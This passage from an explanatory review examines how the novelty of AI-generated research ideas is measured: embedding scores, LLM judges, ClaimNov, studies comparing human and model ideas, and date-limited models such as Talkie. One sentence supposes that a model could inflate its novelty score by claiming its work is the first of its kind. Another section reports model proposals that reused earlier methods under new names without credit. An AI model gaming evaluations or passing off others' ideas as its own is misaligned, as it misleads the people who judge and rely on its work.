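| 25% of claims added | 66 | 53 | 43 | 50 |
| Pool from a distant topic | 100 | 99 | 46 | 89 |
| Oldest window against the next | 73 | 59 | 31 | 60 |
| Third window against the newest | 60 | 52 | 32 | 54 |
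| All four windows in order | 24 | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| Later papers against the newest window | 42 | 36 | 31 | 40 |

Random scores would pass about half the time, or one time in 24 when the test is to put all four windows in order. Embedding measures find copies and paraphrases almost perfectly, and more reliably than the two methods that use language models. No method handles scattered claims or time well.

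Liu and Zhai count an unchanged score as a failure, so measures with similar pass rates can fail in different ways. When they added a quarter of a paper's claims to the pool, relative neighbor density moved in the right direction for 53 percent of papers, stayed the same for 44 percent and moved in the wrong direction for 3 percent. The score from The AI Scientist's judge moved in the right direction for 50 percent and the wrong direction for 49 percent, about what chance would produce.

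This failure matters for AI output because a model that takes one claim from each of several papers produces the pattern that the embedding measures miss. The combination may still be new, and the axiom allows for that because it requires only that the idea score lower than it would if none of its claims were known.

Liu and Zhai found the same weakness in real disputes. They collected 197 cases in which a reviewer for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had named an earlier paper to argue that a submission was not novel. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the submission's minimum distance in 25 percent of cases and its neighbor density in 34 percent. NovaScore fell in 47 cases and rose in 47. Minimum distance changes only if the added paper becomes the nearest one, and the papers that reviewers named were typically the eighth nearest. An evaluator who relied on minimum distance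 would therefore usually miss the paper that an expert would cite against the submission.

The results for time suggest that embeddings pick up a period's vocabulary more than its ideas. By minimum distance, papers were on average slightly further from later work (0.259) than from the newest earlier work (0.252), even though later work is more likely to have absorbed their ideas. No method reliably gave a paper a lower score even when the later window included a paper citing it. A model's training cutoff could cause a similar error. If the model writes in the vocabulary of its training period, its ideas may look distant from recent papers that have already published them.

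Liu and Zhai present the axioms as necessary but not sufficient conditions. A string of random technical terms would pass the exact-copy probe, because its distance from a copy of itself is zero, but it would still look extremely novel against any ordinary pool.

### Why reviewers' ratings are a poor yardstick

Before they built the benchmark, Liu and Zhai compared novelty scores with the ratings of technical and empirical novelty that ICLR reviewers gave in 2022 and 2023. For each kind of novelty, they took the 100 papers with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest, using only papers on which reviewers agreed. The scores matched the technical novelty ratings poorly, even though papers at the two extremes should be easy to tell apart. The rank correlation was 0.06 for both minimum distance and NovaScore, −0.12 for relative neighbor density and 0.18 for the AI Scientist's judge.

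Wang and colleagues had reported much better results for relative neighbor density, with an AUROC of 0.820 in computer science and 0.765 in biomedicine, but they had built their test sets without expert labels. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a novel item above one that is not novel, so guessing gives 0.5. On the ICLR papers, relative neighbor density had an AUROC of 0.42.

One method, RAG-Novelty, did well. It asks a language model to rate a paper from 1 to 10 after looking up similar papers, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. Liu and Zhai argue that it was detecting quality rather than novelty. ICLR had accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high novelty ratings and rejected 99 of the 100 with low ones, so anything that predicts acceptance will appear to predict novelty. When Liu and Zhai looked only at accepted papers, the correlation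 fell to about zero.

That last step is weaker evidence than it sounds because the accepted group contained 88 papers with high ratings and only one with a low rating. With almost no variation to predict, even a perfect measure of novelty might have shown little correlation.

Two other checks are more convincing. Liu and Zhai replaced RAG-Novelty's search results with those for a random other paper, and the correlation fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. When they added an exact copy of a paper to the pool, RAG-Novelty lowered the paper's score only 28 percent of the time. The model was apparently rating the title and abstract, with almost no effect from the comparison with earlier work.

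Reviewers understandably confuse novelty with quality, since the two usually go together in papers by people. Someone who has found something new also tends to know the field and write about it competently. But a language model can write a polished abstract about an idea that is decades old, so a method trained to agree with reviewers may work on human papers and fail on a model's.

### Novelty checks inside AI-scientist systems

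Systems such as the AI Scientist generate far more ideas than they can test, and most use an automatic novelty check to decide which to pursue. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) audited seven of these checks and added its own, ClaimNov.

The validation required ideas that were certainly old and ideas that were probably new. The old ones came from papers that ICML, a machine learning conference, had selected as spotlights in 2026, all of which first appeared online after the judge model's training cutoff. A language model rewrote each paper as four research proposals, each more heavily disguised than the last. The lightest disguise changed only "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest started from a different theory, left the method unnamed and replaced exact numbers with vague ones. This gave 380 proposals from 95 papers. A good check should reject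 a proposal if its source paper is in the pool and accept it if the source is missing.

The probably new ideas came from 3,000 proposals that a model generated from 30 recent papers. The final set contains 400 proposals for which a second model found none of the contributions in the earlier literature and at least one in papers published after the cutoff. A good check should accept these "later-realized" ideas.

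ClaimNov works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts one to four claims from the proposal and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result.
2. For each claim, the program finds the most similar claims of the same type in earlier papers, usually at least ten.
3. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one.
4. A stronger model reads all the matches and decides whether any one earlier paper solves the same core problem with the same core approach.

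The table compares ClaimNov with four of the seven existing checks. CoI-Agent and ResearchAgent are other systems that generate research ideas, and Chenglei Si and colleagues built their filter for a study of ideas written by language models.

| Check | Disguises rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the source removed (of 380) | Later-realized ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
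| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues caught every copy because it rejected nearly everything. Two other checks rejected none of the ideas that were later realized, because they rejected almost nothing. ClaimNov caught 97 percent of the disguised copies and rejected 1.5 percent of the later-realized ideas. CoI-Agent was nearly as good, and the difference was not statistically clear after Liu and colleagues accounted for several proposals sharing a source.

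A stricter version of ClaimNov rejected a proposal if an earlier paper had established its central claim. It caught all 380 disguises but also rejected 56.8 percent of the later-realized ideas. Judging a proposal by its parts is risky when most research builds on known parts. Swanson's argument, for example, joined two published findings, and only the link between them was new.

The standard version of ClaimNov looks for a single earlier paper that contains the whole idea, much as a patent examiner does when testing for novelty. It kept 91 of 100 proposals into which Liu and colleagues had inserted a contribution from an existing paper, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. But it has no equivalent of patent law's test for obviousness, so an idea that joins two known methods in a way any specialist would have tried can pass. A pass therefore does not rebut the complaint that a model only recombines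 existing ideas.

### What the 97 percent leaves out

The main result comes from disguised copies, each checked against a pool of 20 papers that included the original. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, still far fewer than in a real literature, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised copies, down from 35. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the disguises, generated the ideas and made the final decisions, and all the papers were about AI.

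A model that repeats old work is more likely to arrive at a published idea by accident than to start from one paper and disguise it. Liu and colleagues also tested this case, using 407 generated ideas that a language model had each matched to an earlier paper that did the same thing. ClaimNov rejected only 18 percent of them, while a simpler judge that read the eight nearest abstracts rejected 55 percent.

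That comparison is biased toward the simpler judge, because the model that labelled the ideas had read the same abstracts. But a small check by people gave a similar result. Annotators looked at 15 of the matched ideas and agreed that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of those nine, and the simpler judge rejected seven. However, the simpler judge also rejected three of the six ideas that annotators considered new.

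ClaimNov's low false alarm rate of 1.5 percent needs a similar correction. Annotators reviewed 45 of the later-realized ideas and judged 28 to be new, which suggests that about 40 percent of the full set had been done before. ClaimNov rejected two of the 28 new ideas and none of the 17 old ones. The rate is therefore low partly because ClaimNov accepted old ideas it should have rejected.

The samples are small, and experts often disagree about whether two ideas are the same. Still, accidental repetition is the common case when checking a model's proposals, and ClaimNov has been poor at catching it. A rejection from ClaimNov is fairly good evidence that an idea is old, but a pass is weak evidence that it is new.

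### Language models as judges of novelty

LENS, RAG-Novelty, ClaimNov and the AI Scientist's check all rely on a language model's judgment at some step. When the text being judged was also written by a language model, several of the judging model's tendencies bias its judgments in the same direction.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions from real papers. Model judges rated the model-written questions as highly novel, and favoured them even more strongly in direct comparisons. Experts in the field preferred the questions from the papers, which they found broader and less obvious. The judges agreed much more closely with the experts when they were told to look for narrowness, meaning questions that stay too close to their source material. The judges could apparently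 recognise this fault, but did not count it against novelty unless told to.

A paper's own claims of novelty may also influence the scores that models give it. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, had ChatGPT score 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. They searched the abstracts for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. Articles with such a phrase scored higher on average in all four main subject groups, and in 30 of 34 narrower fields the gap was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. The phrases may not have caused the higher scores, since authors with new results may be more likely to claim novelty. If the phrases did raise scores, a model being evaluated could raise its score by describing its own work as the first of its kind.

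Confidently written nonsense can also score well for novelty. Carlos Arleo, an independent researcher whose tool received a special mention in the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, tested the tool on a fake paper with invented units, misapplied physics equations and no data. Arleo reports in *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?* that a panel of AI judges gave the paper 0.70 out of 1, or "Moderately Novel". The score dropped to 0.40 after he added a screen for evidence and testable claims. He has not yet compared the tool's scores with those of human experts.

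Different models can also vary widely in how often they call work novel. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, a system called SEA described the contribution as novel in 83 percent of its claims about novelty, compared with 41 percent for another system, DeepReview, and 62 percent for human reviewers. A lab could therefore double the share of its model's ideas that count as novel just by changing the reviewer.

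*PRISM* also describes an imbalance that affects both people and models. A reviewer who calls an idea new appears to be right whenever a search finds no close match, but one who calls it old has to find the specific paper. Any gap in the search therefore favours a judgement of novelty, and gaps are most likely for work that is hard to search for, such as an old idea under a new name or a method from another field.

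Better-structured uses of language models do help. Liu and Zhai tested OpenNovelty, which compares each contribution with retrieved papers and must cite its evidence. It identified every exact copy, at least 96 percent of paraphrases and about 77 percent of cases in which they had scattered a paper's claims across the pool of papers, with no false alarms in 99 unaltered cases. They tested it on only two topics, and it uses about half a million tokens per paper. But a user can open the cited paper and check the match, which isn't possible with a bare score.

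Tests of these judges go out of date quickly. If a judge's training data include the papers in the test, it may recognise them and give the right answer from memory. Liu and colleagues used papers that appeared after March 2026 because their judge's training data ended in January, and they would have to rebuild the test set for a newer model. In October 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a benchmark of novelty judges with an automated pipeline for building new test sets (Wiggers, 2026, *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*).

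## What the measures find in AI research ideas and papers

The largest direct comparison of human and AI research ideas relied on expert judges. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) gave 49 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, ten days to write one research proposal each. The proposals had to be about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better answers. The writers of the five proposals that reviewers liked best each earned a $1,000 bonus.

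The AI proposals came from a program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. The program removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked them in a tournament in which the model repeatedly chose the better of two. A language model then rewrote every proposal, including the human ones, in the same style. In a small test, experts could not tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews of the proposals.

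Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. The difference was still statistically significant when Si and colleagues averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but those gaps could easily be due to chance.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because it set the model's best ideas, as chosen by the model, against fairly ordinary ideas from experts. Most of the experts thought of one idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of the ideas they had worked on. The model wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, but 95 percent were near-duplicates of others, and the share of new ideas in each batch kept falling as it wrote more. It entered the winners of a tournament among the roughly 200 distinct ideas that remained.

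Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An average over dozens of ideas can still be informative, but the rating of a single proposal provides very little information.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited researchers to turn the proposals into finished projects. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the central method. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then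 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind.

The table gives the average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas as proposals and as finished projects.

| | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, finished | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
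| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which is the study's most certain result. It is less certain that the finished AI projects were worse. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human projects were significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. None of the differences is significant if each project is counted once.

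Part of the drop came from plans that were too ambitious. The AI proposal "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" called for native speakers of several languages to rate the results, which excited its first reviewers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution for five other AI ideas and no human ones. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

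The AI ideas lost a full point on novelty and the human ideas lost none, even though an idea does not become less new because it fails to work. The second panel may have recognised familiar methods more easily in a paper with working code, or it may have marked down disappointing projects on every criterion, including novelty, as conference reviewers seem to do. Either way, an expert's novelty rating of a two-page proposal is a poor guide to the rating the same idea will get as a finished project.

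All the ideas concerned prompting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so the exact scores say little about current systems.

### Ideas with an unnamed source

Reviewers who are asked how novel an idea seems may not look very hard for its source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to assume that a document was plagiarised and to find its source. The 50 documents were all written by models. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 new proposals with the program from the 2024 study, and the rest were four samples that Si and colleagues had published and ten showcase papers by the AI Scientist.

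The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to check the high scores. The authors confirmed a 5 for 14 percent of the documents and a 4 for another 10 percent. Including the cases in which the authors could not be reached raises the total from 24 to 36 percent.

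One of the published samples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Its method matched one in a 2023 paper step by step but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for what the 2023 paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper agreed that the two methods were the same. The expert reviewers in the original study had not noticed this.

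Gupta and Pruthi count scores of both 4 and 5 as plagiarism, but only a 5 means that the document is a copy. One earlier source contains essentially the whole idea, so the document would fail the novelty test in patent law. On these figures, about one document in seven was a copy of this kind. A document with a 4 combines several sources without naming them, which is bad scholarship but still recombination.

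The experts did not search for the sources of human proposals, so nobody knows what share of those would have scored 4 or 5. They had also been told to expect plagiarism, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time, and a source they missed made the model's proposal look more original than it was.

The program already had a novelty filter, which searched for similar papers and asked Claude to compare them with each proposal, but it removed only about 1 percent of proposals. The same filter rejected almost everything in the audit by Liu and colleagues, so its strictness evidently depends on how it is run. To find out where such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Claude recognised 89 percent of the copies when it was given the original paper, but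 51 percent when it had to find the original through a search engine. Turnitin, the plagiarism checker many universities use, caught none of the 36 copies it was given.

### Models build bridges

A novelty rating can be too high because the model copied an idea or because it tends to produce a certain kind of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for such tendencies by giving models the same starting points that human researchers seemed to have had.

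The study began with 11,683 published papers, about half from three leading machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. A language model summarised each paper's central idea as a motivation and a method, then selected from the paper's related work the few earlier studies that had most directly shaped the idea, about six per paper. It was told to leave out any study if the authors would probably have had the same idea without it, if it had contributed nothing specific, or if there was a more recent and direct source. For each paper, nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies, but not the paper itself, and each proposed one new idea.

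Chen and colleagues sorted all the ideas, human and AI, by the reason for doing the work and by the kind of contribution. The seven reasons were a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, a lack of evidence, disconnected bodies of work that could be bridged, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources such as time or data. The contribution could be synthesis, extending earlier work to new conditions, making it more reliable, formal theory, systematic measurement, building a system, or optimisation.

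The table shows how often the central reason was a bridge and how often the central contribution was synthesis.

| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, all fields | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Bridge, machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Bridge, *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis, all fields | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Synthesis, machine learning | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
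| Synthesis, *Nature Communications* | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

When each idea was reduced to a single sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34 percent of the ideas from two of the models and 2 percent of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing something, such as a faulty component of an existing method, or separating two things that earlier work had treated together.

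Most of the models' ideas were not crude combinations. The labelling program flagged 0.1 percent of the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as superficial stitching, and rated Sonnet's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones. But about 47 percent of Sonnet's ideas were bridges, and the reasons behind about 35 percent would have to change for the mix of reasons to match that of the human papers. Different models also proposed similar ideas. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked from the same papers, their ideas had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to each other, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 to the human idea.

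Chen and colleagues tested whether the set-up had caused the preference. Their original instructions used the word "synthesizing", so they tried more neutral wording. The share of bridges fell from 50 to 45 percent for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52 to 55 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving the models summaries of the full papers increased the share for both, as did letting them reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's share from 50 to 71 percent.

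Every version of the task still gave the model about six papers and asked for one idea based on them, which encourages connecting them. The human authors had chosen their own problems, and nobody gave researchers the same reading lists to see how often their ideas would bridge the papers. The labels are also less certain than the reported agreement of over 0.8 between program and people suggests, because the two people who checked them could see the program's answer first. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain gaps as wide as those in machine learning, but part of the difference probably comes from the task.

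The preference distorts any score that rewards unusual combinations. Suppose a score counts an idea as novel if it joins two topics that researchers rarely join, and 40 percent of bridging ideas and 10 percent of other ideas pass, whether a person or a model wrote them. If 12 percent of human ideas are bridges, about 14 percent of human ideas pass. If 60 percent of a model's ideas are bridges, 28 percent pass. The model looks twice as novel, although its bridges are no more unusual than a person's. The commonness score, which is based on how rarely journals are cited together, would have the same bias, since someone who replaces one component of a method can usually cite the ordinary sources of a single field. A fairer test would compare a model's bridges with human bridges and separately report how many ideas of each type the model produces.

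### Asking for analogies

Some researchers have turned the habit into a technique. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, had a model list the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, find a problem in a distant field with the same relations, and look there for a solution. For example, a model compared the sources of electrical signals in the brain with earthquakes, since surface sensors pick up waves from both, and suggested borrowing a method that seismologists use to locate earthquakes relative to one another.

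One study tested three models on 50 research problems and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. When the models simply proposed solutions, 150 answers to a problem amounted to about 6 distinct ones. Asking for solutions from other fields raised this to about 8, and analogies raised it to about 16.

A language model that consulted the literature rated 50 to 69 percent of the analogy-based solutions as novel, depending on which model had proposed them. It rated 22 to 38 percent of the solutions from other fields as novel, and under 10 percent of those from the plain request. When people compared an analogy-based solution with one from another field, they found the analogy-based one more novel 78 percent of the time and considered it a reasonable approach 67 percent of the time.

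These scores rise partly by design, because the prompt always requires a bridge to a distant field. The earthquake method is also new only to brain researchers. Better evidence comes from four biomedical problems on which Shen and colleagues tried the suggestions. One of the resulting methods set new records on two datasets for predicting the properties of short strands of DNA or RNA, and the others also did well against established methods. Four successes don't show how often such suggestions work, but they do show that some unusual pairings are useful.

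### Scoring ideas by later papers

Instead of asking whether an idea looks new, one can wait to see whether researchers pursue it. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had a Llama model propose 200 ideas in AI research, half of them with access to papers from before June 2023 and half with only the name of a topic. A program compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025 and kept those whose embeddings were nearly identical to the idea's, with a similarity of at least 0.96. Each matching paper was worth

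0.6 × citations (rescaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a top conference

and the idea's score was that of its best match, or 0 if it had none.

Ideas from the version that read papers scored 0.297 on average, against 0.119 for ideas from the other version. A language model judge rated the two sets as equally good overall and the other version's ideas as more novel. Among the ideas based on papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

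One would expect a negative correlation with novelty even from a good judge. Semantic novelty is distance from earlier papers, while HindSight gives higher scores to ideas close to later ones, and later papers mostly resemble earlier ones. An idea copied from a 2022 paper could match dozens of 2024 papers that use the same method, and the score doesn't subtract the idea's similarity to work from before June 2023.

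The dates are also a problem because the model's training data ran until December 2023 and could have included papers from the six months after June 2023, which Jiang describes as a safety margin. One of the successes Jiang highlights is a match with IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023. The median score for ideas based on papers was 0.403, almost exactly the 0.4 that a match earns for appearing at a top conference, so citations added almost nothing to a typical idea's score.

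Jiang acknowledges that the score penalises original ideas nobody has taken up yet. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined that objection in a much larger study, *IdeaTaste*. Agents built on six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. A model judge then checked how many papers from 2026 had a counterpart among the proposals, comparing the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

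Papers on the same subject often resemble one another, so Zhong and colleagues also matched the 2026 papers with each other to get a human baseline. On average, the proposals reached 18 percent of that baseline. They came much closer on the problem and the motivation than on the solution. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because a researcher publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from January and the agents could not. Most of the models were also small or fast versions, not their makers' strongest.

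Zhong and colleagues labelled agent proposals and human papers on automated research by task and method. Agents that could see one another's proposals produced 3,441 distinct task-method pairs, compared with 2,871 in the same number of human papers. These agents covered only about half of the pairs that people used, weighted by how common each pair was. By a count of distinct pairs, the agents would therefore look more inventive than the researchers, although their proposals rarely matched the ideas that people pursued.

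To test whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, eleven reviewers rated 192 documents without being told who had written them. They put the chance of success at 47 out of 100 for proposals with no human counterpart, 54 for those with one, and about 71 for the human papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas were weaker. However, reviewers labelled 86 percent of the proposals as AI-written, so the test was not effectively blind. Matching a human paper did not guarantee quality either, since the model that matched the most papers, Llama 4 Scout, got the lowest ratings.

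### Papers that people write with AI

Three studies examined published papers instead of ideas. Their results seem to conflict on whether AI makes research more novel, but the studies measured different things.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared papers that used AI as a research method with a random sample of other papers, over a million in total. It defines creativity as novelty combined with usefulness, and measures usefulness by citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, depending on the measure. Researchers who applied an existing AI tool gained most on unusual combinations, while those who adapted AI to their own problem did relatively better at introducing new phrases.

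Scientists who adopt AI may differ from those who don't in funding, skill or ambition, and AI was a fashionable subject that attracted citations. Citation habits may also have raised the scores for unusual combinations, as they may have in *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*. The study provides little evidence about chatbots, because one of its measures counts ten years of citations to each paper and the data end in May 2025.

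In *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, Safari and Babaei (2026) studied 13,847 articles from 2020 to 2025. They measured how far each article's title and abstract was from the ten most similar articles of the previous two years. After 2022, this distance fell by 0.176 standard deviations, or about 7 percentile points, relative to other articles when the first author worked in a country where English is not the dominant language.

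Before 2023, those articles had been more distant by about 0.2 standard deviations, so the two groups mostly converged. Safari and Babaei could not observe who used a chatbot. They also rescaled the scores within each year, so the study cannot show whether novelty fell overall. The groups may have converged because chatbots made the English of the abstracts more uniform while the research stayed the same.

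Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared full texts. For each of eight fields and each year from 2015 to 2025, they took 300 papers and searched 3,000 papers from the preceding five years for passages with nearly the same meaning. The fixed number matters because a growing literature would offer more chances of a match. They also excluded pairs that shared five consecutive words, so verbatim copying would not count.

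The matched share of the text roughly tripled, from an average of 0.43 percent in 2015 to 2020 to 1.34 percent in 2025. A quarter of the 2025 papers contained at least one match. The matched share nearly doubled in a second database. The later paper cited the earlier one in only about 5 percent of the matched pairs.

Doron-Arad and Mossel then used a language model to identify pairs that expressed the same scientific proposition. It found 139 in 2025, more than five times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020. But the model checked only passages that had already matched, and the number of those had also grown more than fourfold since 2015, so the increase is weak evidence that ideas are converging separately from wording. Two papers can also share a proposition in their background sections and have quite different findings.

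Nearly 99 percent of the text in 2025 still had no match in the sample. The 300 papers for each field and year were the top search results rather than a random selection, but the trend held in both the higher-ranked and lower-ranked halves. The increase began in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots cannot have started it, though they may have sped it up.

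## Tests that withhold knowledge from a model

Distance scores measure how far an output is from earlier work. Researchers can instead take an idea that people already have, withhold it from a model, and see whether the model reaches it. The idea is already known to be good, so a string of random terms cannot pass. The score also doesn't depend on how close the idea is to its sources. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1986 passes if it proposes fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome.

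Bekhuis suggested a test like this for literature-mining software, where withholding knowledge takes only a date filter. A language model acquires its knowledge during training, so researchers have to train a new model on old text, make an existing model forget something, or test an existing model on discoveries made after its training cutoff.

### The 1911 question

In the best-known of these tests, suggested by Hassabis, a model with no information from after 1911 would have to find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hassabis raised the idea at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 as a way to test for general intelligence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed a similar test for other breakthroughs, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. The AI could request only experiments that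 scientists of the period could have run. Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, had suggested giving researchers a date-limited model to see whether they could use it to go beyond the knowledge of its period.

A model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff would have much of the knowledge behind general relativity. Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. One could describe general relativity as a combination of these published parts, but Einstein needed four more years to find the right equations, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

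Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, predicts that a language model would fail such a test. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction draws conclusions from premises, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction guesses a hypothesis that would explain an observation. He argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach his axioms by induction, and could not deduce them because axioms are premises. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed an abductive "jump", and that language models are structurally incapable of one.

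The argument shows that Einstein did not find his theory by fitting data, but it is less convincing about language models. The scientific literature before 1911 contains thousands of cases in which someone guessed at an explanation, and a model might learn to make such guesses from them. If a model trained only on that literature found general relativity, Zahavy would be wrong. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because a small or badly trained model could fail for many other reasons.

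### A model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released Talkie in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose this cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States.

They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on modern web text, so any difference between the two should come from the text. On average, Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, even after Levine and colleagues removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. Removing them roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

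Levine and colleagues' most useful test for generalization uses Python, which dates from 1991 and so appears in no text from 1930. They put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and asked models to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. The old-text models' correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example.

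In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. Talkie copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. The answer would score very low on n-gram novelty because it is almost identical to the function in the prompt, but the change was correct, and Levine and colleagues suggest that it shows some understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts per problem, luck could also explain some of the successes.

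They also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The test measures how well the model anticipates later events, but not whether it could have invented anything.

In April, Levine and colleagues were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the models that proved open conjectures in 2026. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. Talkie's training text is also almost all English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he built on published in German. The surviving text alone may not be enough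 to train a strong model for Hassabis's test.

### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something closer to Hassabis's test in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model with 3.29 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then trained it further on physics texts. He then gave the model descriptions of observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, to see whether it would arrive at ideas from quantum mechanics or relativity.

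The model mostly failed. According to 张, it could produce plausible physics language but usually imitated the phrasing of old texts. A few answers were interesting. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy.

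But George Stokes had suggested in the late 1890s that the newly discovered X-rays were irregular pulses in the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. The model may have been repeating a theory from its training text. Searching that text for similar passages would help show whether it was, so distance scores can help check this kind of test.

The example also shows how hindsight can affect grading. A reader who knows about photons will see one in the model's answer, while a physicist of 1899 might have seen Stokes's theory. A grader could avoid this by deciding beforehand what counts as success. For the photoelectric effect, success could mean predicting that the electrons' maximum energy rises linearly with the light's frequency. Einstein made that prediction in 1905, and Robert Millikan confirmed it about a decade later.

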